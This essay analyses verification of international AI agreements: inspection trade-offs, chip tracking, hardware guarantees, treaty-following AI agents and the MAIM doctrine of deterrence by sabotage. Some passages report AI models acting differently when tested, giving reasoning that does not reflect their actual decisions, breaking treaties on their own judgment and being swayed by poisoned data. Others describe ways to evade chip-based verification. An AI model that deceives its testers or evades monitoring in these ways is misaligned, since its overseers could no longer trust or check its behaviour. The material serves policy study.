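In their model, one state could arm in secret and another wants to make sure it doesn't. The second state can watch from outside with spies and satellites. If this monitoring is likely enough to catch cheating, the two can make a deal without inspectors. Otherwise, a deal requires the first state to let inspectors in, and there is some minimum level of inspection at which cheating is no longer worthwhile.

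But inspectors also see things that would be useful in a war, such as the position of air defences or how little ammunition is left in a depot. The more they see, the more their government could gain by attacking or arming. Above some maximum level of inspection, the government would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. A deal is possible only if the minimum level of inspection is no higher than this maximum.

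Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deal is worth 10 to the two states together. The inspected state could get 4 by expelling the inspectors and arming, so the deal can give the inspecting state at most 6. The inspecting state could get 5 from a war fought using only what its spies know, and every ten percentage points that inspection adds to the chance of detection raise this by 0.5. Inspection can therefore add at most 20 points before the inspecting state would do better by going to war. If spies alone have a 20 percent chance of detecting cheating, inspection can raise it to at most 40 percent. A deal works if a 30 percent chance is enough to deter cheating, but fails if deterrence takes 60 percent.

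If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the maximum would disappear. Coe and Vaynman show that the states could then always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Their result is more optimistic than that of the model in the first section because they assume that inspectors can catch a cheater before it has gained much.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a good test because the negotiators changed the inspections while the weapons stayed much the same. Crews could move the missiles by truck at night, so satellites could not count them reliably. In the talks of 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later decided that they couldn't accept the proposal either, since Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and industrial processes. In the second round,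 from 1985, the Americans asked for access to only one missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the others. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments accepted that risk.

Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, deserves some of the credit along with the new inspections. His Politburo concluded that the Soviet military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty from leadership changes can make arms control possible.

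A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether a state was complying would avoid the problem, but another state can infiltrate it. In the 1990s, the CIA penetrated the UN's inspection teams in Iraq and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and security service, and American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons.

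### What inspectors could check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say inspectors have to confirm that a state used its declared computing power as it claims and that it has no large undeclared supply. The RAND working paper, which has not been formally peer reviewed, describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features in AI chips, taps on the network between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss many of the same methods but say more about counting chips and visiting data centres.

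| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies and satellite images | Secret sites, purchases and orders | Whatever spies can reach, without the state's consent | In use |
| Chip tracking | Chips missing from declared sites | The number and location of chips | Inspectors could count chips now; remote location checks need more secure chips |
| Data-centre inspection | False accounts of how a site used its chips | Possibly models, data and code | Visits could start now; repeating the work safely needs computers that both sides trust |
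| Network taps and power sensors | Work that does not match the declaration | Traffic between chips, or patterns of power use | Needs research and new equipment |
| Security features in chips | Almost anything the chip computes | Potentially the most of any method | Some features are on sale, but may not withstand a hostile state |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation the staff know about | Other secrets the staff know | Could start with little preparation |

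A remote location check measures how quickly a chip responds to a signal from a server at a known place. If the response arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. Each chip signs its responses with a secret key. Someone who extracted the key could put it in another computer and make the chip appear to be where it isn't.

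Both teams think most of the technology is unfinished. Scher and Thiergart write that the vast majority of the methods they examined need years of research. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the devices in and around chips until researchers make substantial progress. The teams disagree somewhat about whistleblower programmes and interviews. Scher and Thiergart call them "likely to be effective", while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are.

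### Following a secret training run

Suppose a government joins a treaty like MIRI's draft and then secretly trains a model with $10^{26}$ operations, a hundred times the draft's limit. By the draft's figures, this would take about 6,000 H100 chips running for six months. The chips would cost nearly $190 million.

The government first has to get the chips. If it takes them from declared sites that hold 100,000, inspectors who look for 50 randomly chosen chips have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Inspectors would have to make each chip perform a calculation rather than just read its label, because smugglers can move labels. The government could also try to buy unregistered chips, but only a few factories make the chips, so Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips from the factory than search for hidden data centres.

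The government then has to house the chips. With cooling, 6,000 H100s need roughly 8 megawatts of power. A satellite might show the cooling equipment, though an existing factory could hide it. If the government split the chips among 60 sites, each would use less power than a large supermarket and be much harder to find, but the chips would have to exchange data over long distances, which could slow the training.

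Alternatively, the government could hide the run inside a declared data centre and claim that the chips were answering customers' questions. Inspectors could repeat random pieces of the declared work on a computer both sides trust, and use power meters to estimate how much work the chips actually did. In a centre with 100,000 chips, the secret run would take up 6 percent of capacity, so the error in the inspectors' estimate would have to be smaller than that. Baker and colleagues list working out how much power a given workload should use as an open research problem.

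Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler check that needs no access to code. Inspectors could divide a data centre's chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still send text to customers, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently.

The last weakness is the staff. If 100 people know about the run and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is 63 percent. With ten people, it is 10 percent.

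If each of the six layers had a 20 percent chance of exposing the run and the layers were independent, the combined chance would be 74 percent. That is far above the 11 percent needed to deter the mild temptation described in the first section, but below the 94 percent needed to deter the strong one. The real figure would probably be lower, because a small and loyal team could defeat both the interviews and the whistleblower programme.

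Verification can also deter a government by making secrecy expensive. If unregistered chips cost twice as much and splitting them among many sites halves their efficiency, the run costs four times as much, or about $750 million. A large state could afford this, but it would also need 12,000 chips instead of 6,000, and probably more staff, which would give inspectors more to find.

### The same checks on a drone

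Suppose a treaty bans drones from attacking people without an operator's approval. An army's drone recognises soldiers but attacks only after its operator approves. A programmer could remove the approval step by changing a few lines of code.

Tracking AI chips would not reveal the change, because it needs no large training run. A satellite image would show the same drone before and after. Inspectors could find the permitted software on Monday, and the army could install a different version on Tuesday. The army could promise to use only software with an approved digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. But inspectors would have to examine the program before approving it and trust whatever device reported the fingerprint afterwards.

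Examining the program would also show inspectors which camouflage fools the drone and how well it copes with jamming. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst when a capability is small, quick to deploy at many sites and similar to civilian technology, and when other military secrets are stored nearby. Targeting software meets all these conditions. Whistleblowers might still report a change, but few soldiers will report their own army to foreign inspectors during a war.

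Large training runs are easier to verify because they are slow and need a lot of equipment from a few suppliers. Coe and Vaynman similarly compare producing nuclear material with turning it into a weapon. Reactors and enrichment plants are typically large and few, while weapons work can be done quickly at many military bases and can look like tests of ordinary explosives. This helps explain why the 2015 agreement with Iran provided for extensive monitoring of its civilian nuclear plants but not of its military bases. Training runs will become harder to verify, however, as training becomes more efficient.

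A treaty could make weapon autonomy easier to verify by also banning civilian software that recognises people, but rescue services use such software. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe this as a general dilemma, since almost all technology has some civilian use and states do not want to limit valuable civilian uses. Governments faced the same dilemma with aircraft between the world wars, because factories could quickly switch from making airliners to making bombers and nobody was willing to give up airliners.

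### Chips that prove or enforce compliance

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would put part of the inspection inside the computer. A second processor would sit next to each AI chip in a sealed enclosure and report on the chip's activity in a form outsiders could check. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips it connects to. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the device could destroy the chip. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

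The second processor could either report a violation or prevent it. A reporting device might show that a training run had passed $10^{24}$ operations and leave the response to governments. An enforcing device would stop the run at the limit, which matters because a large data centre could pass it within hours. But whoever controlled an enforcing device could also shut down a rival's hospitals or banks. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

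Rivals would also have to trust the device itself. Aarne and Petrie propose that two groups of countries could each supply a processor built to the same specification, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Each group could also make one of two nested enclosures. A hidden flaw in one group's part would then not be enough to defeat the system. They think buyers could tolerate the duplication if, for example, it raised the extra cost from 5 to 10 percent.

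International inspectors would watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching a manufacturer that had compromised 1,000 devices. The chance would be over 99 percent for the 6,000 devices needed in the secret training run, but only 1 percent for ten devices. Sampling is therefore much better at protecting a training cap than at preventing model theft, because a thief may need just one compromised device.

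FlexHEGs would do little about the drone. Aarne and Petrie propose them for the most powerful AI chips. Their proposal could probably exempt consumer graphics chips, so the small processor in a drone would likely be exempt too. They also list military hardware as a possible application, but an army would then have to go into battle with a device that its enemy had helped design, and trust that the enemy could not use it to disable the drone.

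### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, a law article, proposes building AI agents that would carry out their government's instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. It adapts a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and others for agents that obey domestic law. The article focuses on agents that governments use themselves, so its proposal would not directly cover a company's agents like those that broke into Hugging Face. States could extend the rule to companies through domestic law.

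Suppose a treaty forbids AI agents to attack hospitals' networks or "systems on which hospitals depend". An officer tells an agent to shut down an electricity substation that powers an enemy radar. In the simplest design, the agent would write out its reasoning before acting:

1. It looks for possible breaches in the order and in its own plan, and finds that the substation also supplies a hospital.
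2. It finds the relevant clause and considers what "depend" could mean, given that the hospital has a backup generator.
3. If the text does not settle this, it consults other international law and any rulings by a body that the treaty names.
4. It estimates the chance that the attack would be a breach, perhaps 30 percent, and compares this with the legal risk the treaty allows, perhaps 5 percent.
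5. Because the risk is too high, it refuses and may suggest another way to disable the radar.

The agent could apply the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties' rules for interpreting treaties. These start from the usual meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They also take account of the parties' later agreements and practice, and of the negotiating records if the meaning is still unclear. Because an agent can read long documents, governments could write far more detailed treaties that name individual power stations or undersea cables.

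AI systems are already fairly good at legal argument. In a 2025 international law competition, judges gave anonymous AI-written submissions average to superior scores, although they found the legal analysis weak. A more serious problem is that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying customary international law but failed to use it. A model may also learn to favour the interpretation its government wants.

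Outsiders could try to influence the agent as well. A pro-Russian network published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence chatbots' answers, and tests found that leading chatbots repeated its false claims at least a third of the time. A government could similarly publish false evidence of how states had applied a treaty. The article suggests that agents could accept only authenticated records, which would help if the parties agreed on who authenticates them.

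An agent's interpretation would guide its own behaviour but would not bind other states. The article argues that independent human experts should keep the final authority, and the parties could create an arbitral body whose rulings every agent would have to consult. The article also predicts that when several interpretations are defensible, states will prefer agents that choose the one favouring their own side. In the example, each side's agents might decide that enemy hospitals do not "depend" on a substation while its diplomats insist that its own hospitals do. Because arbitrators could take months to settle this and an agent could attack within minutes, the treaty would also need a temporary rule, such as refusing every doubtful attack, which armies would dislike.

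Another state would need to know that the agent has this design. The parties could publish the agents' standing instructions and test the agents together until everyone accepted their decisions. But models can behave differently when they recognise a test, and a government could replace the agent after testing. Scher and Thiergart describe a protected area of a chip that runs only approved code and could reveal a replacement by checking whether the tested and deployed models are the same. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

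Treaty-following agents therefore depend on the chip verification described above. They might still make inspection less intrusive, because inspectors could check which agent was running without reading its orders. But a government could comply in its declared data centres and run an unrestricted agent elsewhere. This would involve far fewer chips than the secret training run, so it would be much harder to detect.

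The agent might also reason that the treaty binds only states and that, because it is not a state, it may attack the substation. The article recommends that the treaty expressly cover agents and attribute their actions to the governments that use them.

According to the article, agents that never refuse an order would endanger even their own government, which is its reply to the objection that governments would prefer such agents. They might break a treaty without instructions because they judged it useful. Other states, unable to tell whether anyone had ordered the violation, could assume that someone had and retaliate. Agents loyal to one official could also help that official break domestic law or seize power.

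The article adds that unrestricted AI agents would make a government's promises harder to believe. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or tell the press, and they may fear prosecution. An AI agent has less reason to refuse, tell the press or fear prosecution. In experiments, machines were much more likely than people to comply with requests to cheat. A government that intended to obey a treaty would therefore struggle to convince others that it would, unless it could show that its agents would obey too.

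These replies are persuasive for a government that wants to keep its promises and be believed. They are much weaker for a government that plans to cheat, because an agent that breaks a treaty without written orders gives that government an excuse. Even an honest government loses military options as soon as it restricts its agents, but gains little trust until others can verify the restriction.

According to the article, today's agents are also too unreliable for direct use in this way. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that developers could probably make the systems of that time follow international agreements after a few years of research, but that doing so with more capable systems might be extremely difficult.

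## Deterrence by sabotage instead of a treaty

Most of the devices that would let rivals check each other's AI work still need years of research, and no government has signed a treaty that would use them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can restrain each other without a treaty, by threatening sabotage. A state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to disable its project before it succeeds. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared.

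They argue that a state that alone had superintelligence could threaten its rivals' survival, which gives the rivals reason to act first. That state might invent weapons that made the rivals' nuclear forces useless, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. A promise of good behaviour would not help much. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that an American assurance that superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes would not comfort Russia.

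It is not entirely clear whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation, as Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The original paper describes MAIM as the situation states are already in, while its proponents write in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that they expect it to "become the default regime". The most sensible reading is that they think states will threaten sabotage anyway and want them to do it in a more orderly way.

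### From spying to open attack

The threatened response has several steps:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Agents sabotage the project covertly, for example by corrupting its training data so that the developers blame a bug.
3. Hackers attack it openly, for example by shutting down a data centre's cooling system.
4. Armed forces strike the data centres or their power supply.
5. The conflict widens to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

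Physical strikes are a last resort in this proposal. Escalating step by step gives the other government several chances to stop and lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure is enough.

Under this proposal, rivals would keep deterrence stable by explaining in advance which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They would develop cyberattacks that can disable a project without missiles, and build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill few civilians. They would also need ways to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial one, first through spying and later through inspections. And they should avoid protecting their projects so heavily that sabotage becomes impossible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which calls a similar arrangement "Threat of Sabotage", concludes that each side must be able to see and disrupt the other's work.

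Governments would have to deliberately leave one of their most valuable industries exposed to sabotage. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972 when they limited missile defences, but they needed a treaty to do it, and the more stable versions of MAIM may need one too.

The threat is also hard to reconcile with existing law. The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, so today a state that bombed the data centre would be breaking the law. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance can itself be considered an act of war, and that norms will adapt as governments understand the danger. That may happen, but the first government to act on this view would have to persuade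 others of it in the immediate aftermath of its attack.

### A violation that the rival defines

MAIM has no text or parties, so nobody can violate it as they could a treaty. It still needs a definition of the forbidden act, because a government can avoid provoking an attack only if it knows what would provoke one. The parties to a treaty agree on that definition beforehand, whereas under MAIM each government decides for itself what its rivals may not do, and can change its mind.

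The paper's main candidate for a line that would trigger sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI without human researchers. The paper considers this the most plausible route to a sudden, decisive lead, and also a plausible way to lose control. Its appendix lists further "critical capabilities", including highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology. These are worse triggers for sabotage because a company may reach them unintentionally. MIRI's essay *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty on AI training, points out that a model built to be good at programming will probably also be better at AI research.

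A recursion is also hard to identify. The paper's definition requires "fully autonomous" research, so a laboratory could keep one engineer to approve each experiment and claim that its research did not meet the definition. An outsider could not easily tell whether the engineer's approval was a real check, and the same problem arises with an operator's approval of a drone strike.

Progress is also gradual. If AI did 60 percent of a laboratory's research this year, 80 percent next year and 95 percent the year after, no single step would obviously justify an attack. MIRI calls this "salami slicing", as do Wildeford and Delaney. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. Spies could see these more easily, but a state would then be threatening to destroy a data centre for its size, whatever its owner used it for.

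Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Law also works with vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja concede that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people) is too vague a threshold to shape anyone's behaviour, and they expect continuing talks to make the lines clearer.

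These comparisons make MAIM look better than it should. A government that blacks out a foreign city knows it is attacking someone, but a company training its next model is doing its normal work. The word "reasonable" constrains people because a court eventually decides what it means. Under MAIM, the accusing state decides, possibly within days, and also carries out the punishment.

### How often the alarm would be wrong

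Even if states agreed on a line, a government would have to judge from abroad which projects had crossed it. Suppose that 5 percent of large AI projects are destabilising, and that intelligence agencies flag 90 percent of those and mistakenly flag 10 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 of the 50 destabilising ones and 95 of the 950 others. Of the 140 flagged projects, 45, or about 32 percent, would be destabilising. A government that attacked every flagged project would be wrong about two times in three.

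The numbers are invented, and there are far fewer than 1,000 such projects. But even with 19 harmless projects, the chance of at least one false alarm in each round of assessments would be about 86 percent.

Better evidence helps a lot, but only if it is the right kind.

| Quality of the intelligence | Share of flagged projects that are destabilising | Share of destabilising projects missed |
|---|---|---|
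| Flags 90% of destabilising projects and 10% of others | 32% | 10% |
| Flags 100% and 10% | 34% | 0% |
| Flags 90% and 1% | 83% | 10% |
| Two independent sources, each 90% and 10%, must agree | 81% | 19% |

Cutting false alarms to 1 percent makes a flag much more likely to be correct, while catching every destabilising project barely improves those odds. Requiring a second source helps almost as much as cutting false alarms, but it nearly doubles the number of dangerous projects that are missed, and two agencies that rely on the same satellite images are not independent sources.

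Whether a government attacks also depends on how frightened it is. Let $p$ be the chance that a project is destabilising, $D$ the damage if a destabilising project continues, and $A$ the cost of attacking, including retaliation. If the attack is sure to work, it pays when

$$pD > A.$$

For a flagged project, $p$ is 0.32, so an attack is worthwhile if $D$ is at least a little over three times $A$. For an unflagged project, $p$ is still about 0.006, so a government that put $D$ at 200 times $A$ would attack unflagged projects as well. Reducing false alarms to 1 percent would not stop it, because $p$ for an unflagged project would still be slightly above 0.005, its threshold for an attack. Such a government needs evidence good enough to clear a project, which inspectors can sometimes supply but spies seldom can.

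This is why belief in superintelligence matters so much here. Discussing a RAND paper on preventive attack, the newsletter Import AI says the race for advanced AI makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Mazarr quotes an earlier critique he wrote with two colleagues, warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

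Good evidence would be hard to get. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that MAIM relies too much on counting chips, computing power and data centres. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was racing ahead. It could also miss a real advance, because satellite images don't show better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed far more cheaply than its American competitors, partly through better algorithms, and senior American officials said it had surprised them.

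Arnold adds that governments would have reason to spread false information understating their progress, and that a spy who monitors a project can also steal from it. The two countries also could not monitor each other equally well. Many American laboratories have weak security, while China's leading companies are harder to infiltrate, although they publish many of their models.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that all of this makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They argue that poor visibility would push frightened governments to attack early, and that MAIM at least recommends talks, inspections and milder first steps. They are right that the danger would exist without the doctrine. But Mazarr observes that neither American nor Chinese officials currently seem to expect a sudden strategic defeat. A publicly announced plan for preventive attack might lead them to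 expect one.

### Whether sabotage could stop a project

One problem is that a recursion might finish before a government can respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, but Abecassis finds it plausible that one could move too fast for any response. A government that needs two months to confirm a recursion and another month to decide what to do would be too late if the recursion lasted ten weeks, though it would have plenty of time if it lasted two years.

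Another difficulty is the number of targets. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could rebuild destroyed data centres, move its training elsewhere or go underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think the industry is currently more exposed than these objections imply. Leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that give off too much heat to bury easily, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They seem to be right about today's projects, but sabotage gets harder as training becomes more efficient or spreads over more sites.

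Sabotage also tends to delay projects instead of ending them. Developers monitor training closely and can restore a copy of the model saved before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. Abecassis reports that in the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He admits the sample is limited. If sabotage had an 80 percent chance of holding a project back each year, the project would still have a 67 percent chance of succeeding within five years.

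Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will delay destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. A state that expects sabotage must also divert money from research to protection. If it keeps fortifying its project after repeated warnings, its rivals learn something about its intentions.

But that protection can make the situation more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain. Even a cyberattack could lead to nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear policy, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to nuclear war, and if Washington expects that, the threat won't deter it. Mazarr adds that a state that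 reached superintelligence before the attack came might be able to prevent it, so the threat could give states a reason to race faster.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. MAIM works by disabling a project beforehand, so it needs no forces that survive a first strike, and it doesn't matter whether the victim can tell who did it. They compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

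Iran is a doubtful model because it had no nuclear weapons to respond with, whereas the United States and China both do, and because the attacks left inspectors knowing less than before. The point about attribution also conflicts with another part of their reply, which treats early attacks as a warning that the rival has crossed a line. Developers who blame a failed training run on a bug won't know they have been warned, so it is hard to make sabotage both deniable and a warning.

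### What a restrained state gets

MAIM has advantages over a treaty. It does not require states to sign or ratify anything, or to trust each other. A state cannot escape it by refusing to join or by withdrawing, and no government can veto it. It relies on spying on foreign technology and preparing attacks on it, which intelligence agencies already do.

But only states with strong cyber or military forces can take part. Barbados, for example, would be affected by a superintelligence project, or by a war over one, but could not threaten anyone. MAIM would also do nothing about autonomous drones or a terrorist's use of a chatbot. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose separate measures to keep chips and dangerous capabilities from terrorists.

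The bigger weakness is the incentive. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, in the critique that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observe that a state which halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. It may as well try. Let $V$ be the value of success, $K$ the cost of trying, $s$ the chance that rivals detect and stop the project, and $B$ any benefit that a state receives only while it holds back. Holding back is at least as good as racing if

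$$B \ge (1-s)V - K.$$

With $V=100$, $K=5$ and no benefit for restraint, $s$ must be at least 95 percent. The agencies in the earlier example miss one destabilising project in ten, so they could not reach 95 percent even if every attack succeeded. If a treaty gave members chips, access to models or other benefits worth 20, and took them away from cheaters, $s$ would only have to be 75 percent.

Defenders of MAIM could say that restraint brings a benefit because rivals leave ordinary commercial AI alone, but this is true only as far as rivals can tell which projects are ordinary. Other governments learn from each mistaken attack on a harmless project that restraint does not keep them safe.

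The threat of force and the promise of benefits are compatible. The MIRI draft treaty uses both, but it defines the forbidden training first.

### From threats to an agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence an "organic pathway toward cooperation". They argue that governments won't adopt intrusive verification without a strong reason, and that living under mutual threats would give them one. Wary rivals would also refuse a voluntary halt unless somebody could detect and stop violations, which the tools of MAIM could make possible.

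Abecassis finds part of this circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they cannot tell when to carry out the threat. Spying gives them some information to start with, so the argument is not completely circular. But if spying is too weak to make the threat convincing, he thinks they would have to threaten other targets, such as assets unconnected to dangerous AI, and governments have reason to resist such blackmail.

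Military pressure has both helped and hindered efforts to control other weapons. The threat of American bombing pushed Syria into the chemical weapons treaty, but the strikes on Iran made inspections there harder to resume. Both countries were much weaker than the states threatening them, whereas the United States and China would each be threatening an equal. Their position would be closer to that of the United States and the Soviet Union when they began to limit their missiles, though those two governments had the advantage of being able to count each other's launchers.

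Other writers would start with reassurance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that the United States could reduce the risk of preventive attack by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. Mazarr wants the United States and China to formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would be worth going to war over. That expectation would be wrong if recursive self-improvement turned a lead of a few months into an enormous one, and nobody can rule that out in advance.

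Mazarr also recommends hiding, dispersing and defending data centres so that no rival could expect a first strike to succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise aims to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Both proposals are close to the opposite of MAIM, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable. If the United States followed Mazarr's advice while China believed in MAIM, Chinese officials could see each new bunker as preparation for a bid for dominance.

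A more modest option is to agree on the limit first. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP has since recommended using the existing dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to verify them. Such guidelines would cover much the same activity that MAIM is meant to deter, but China would have helped to define it, and a laboratory could find out that it was close to the limit before anyone attacked it.
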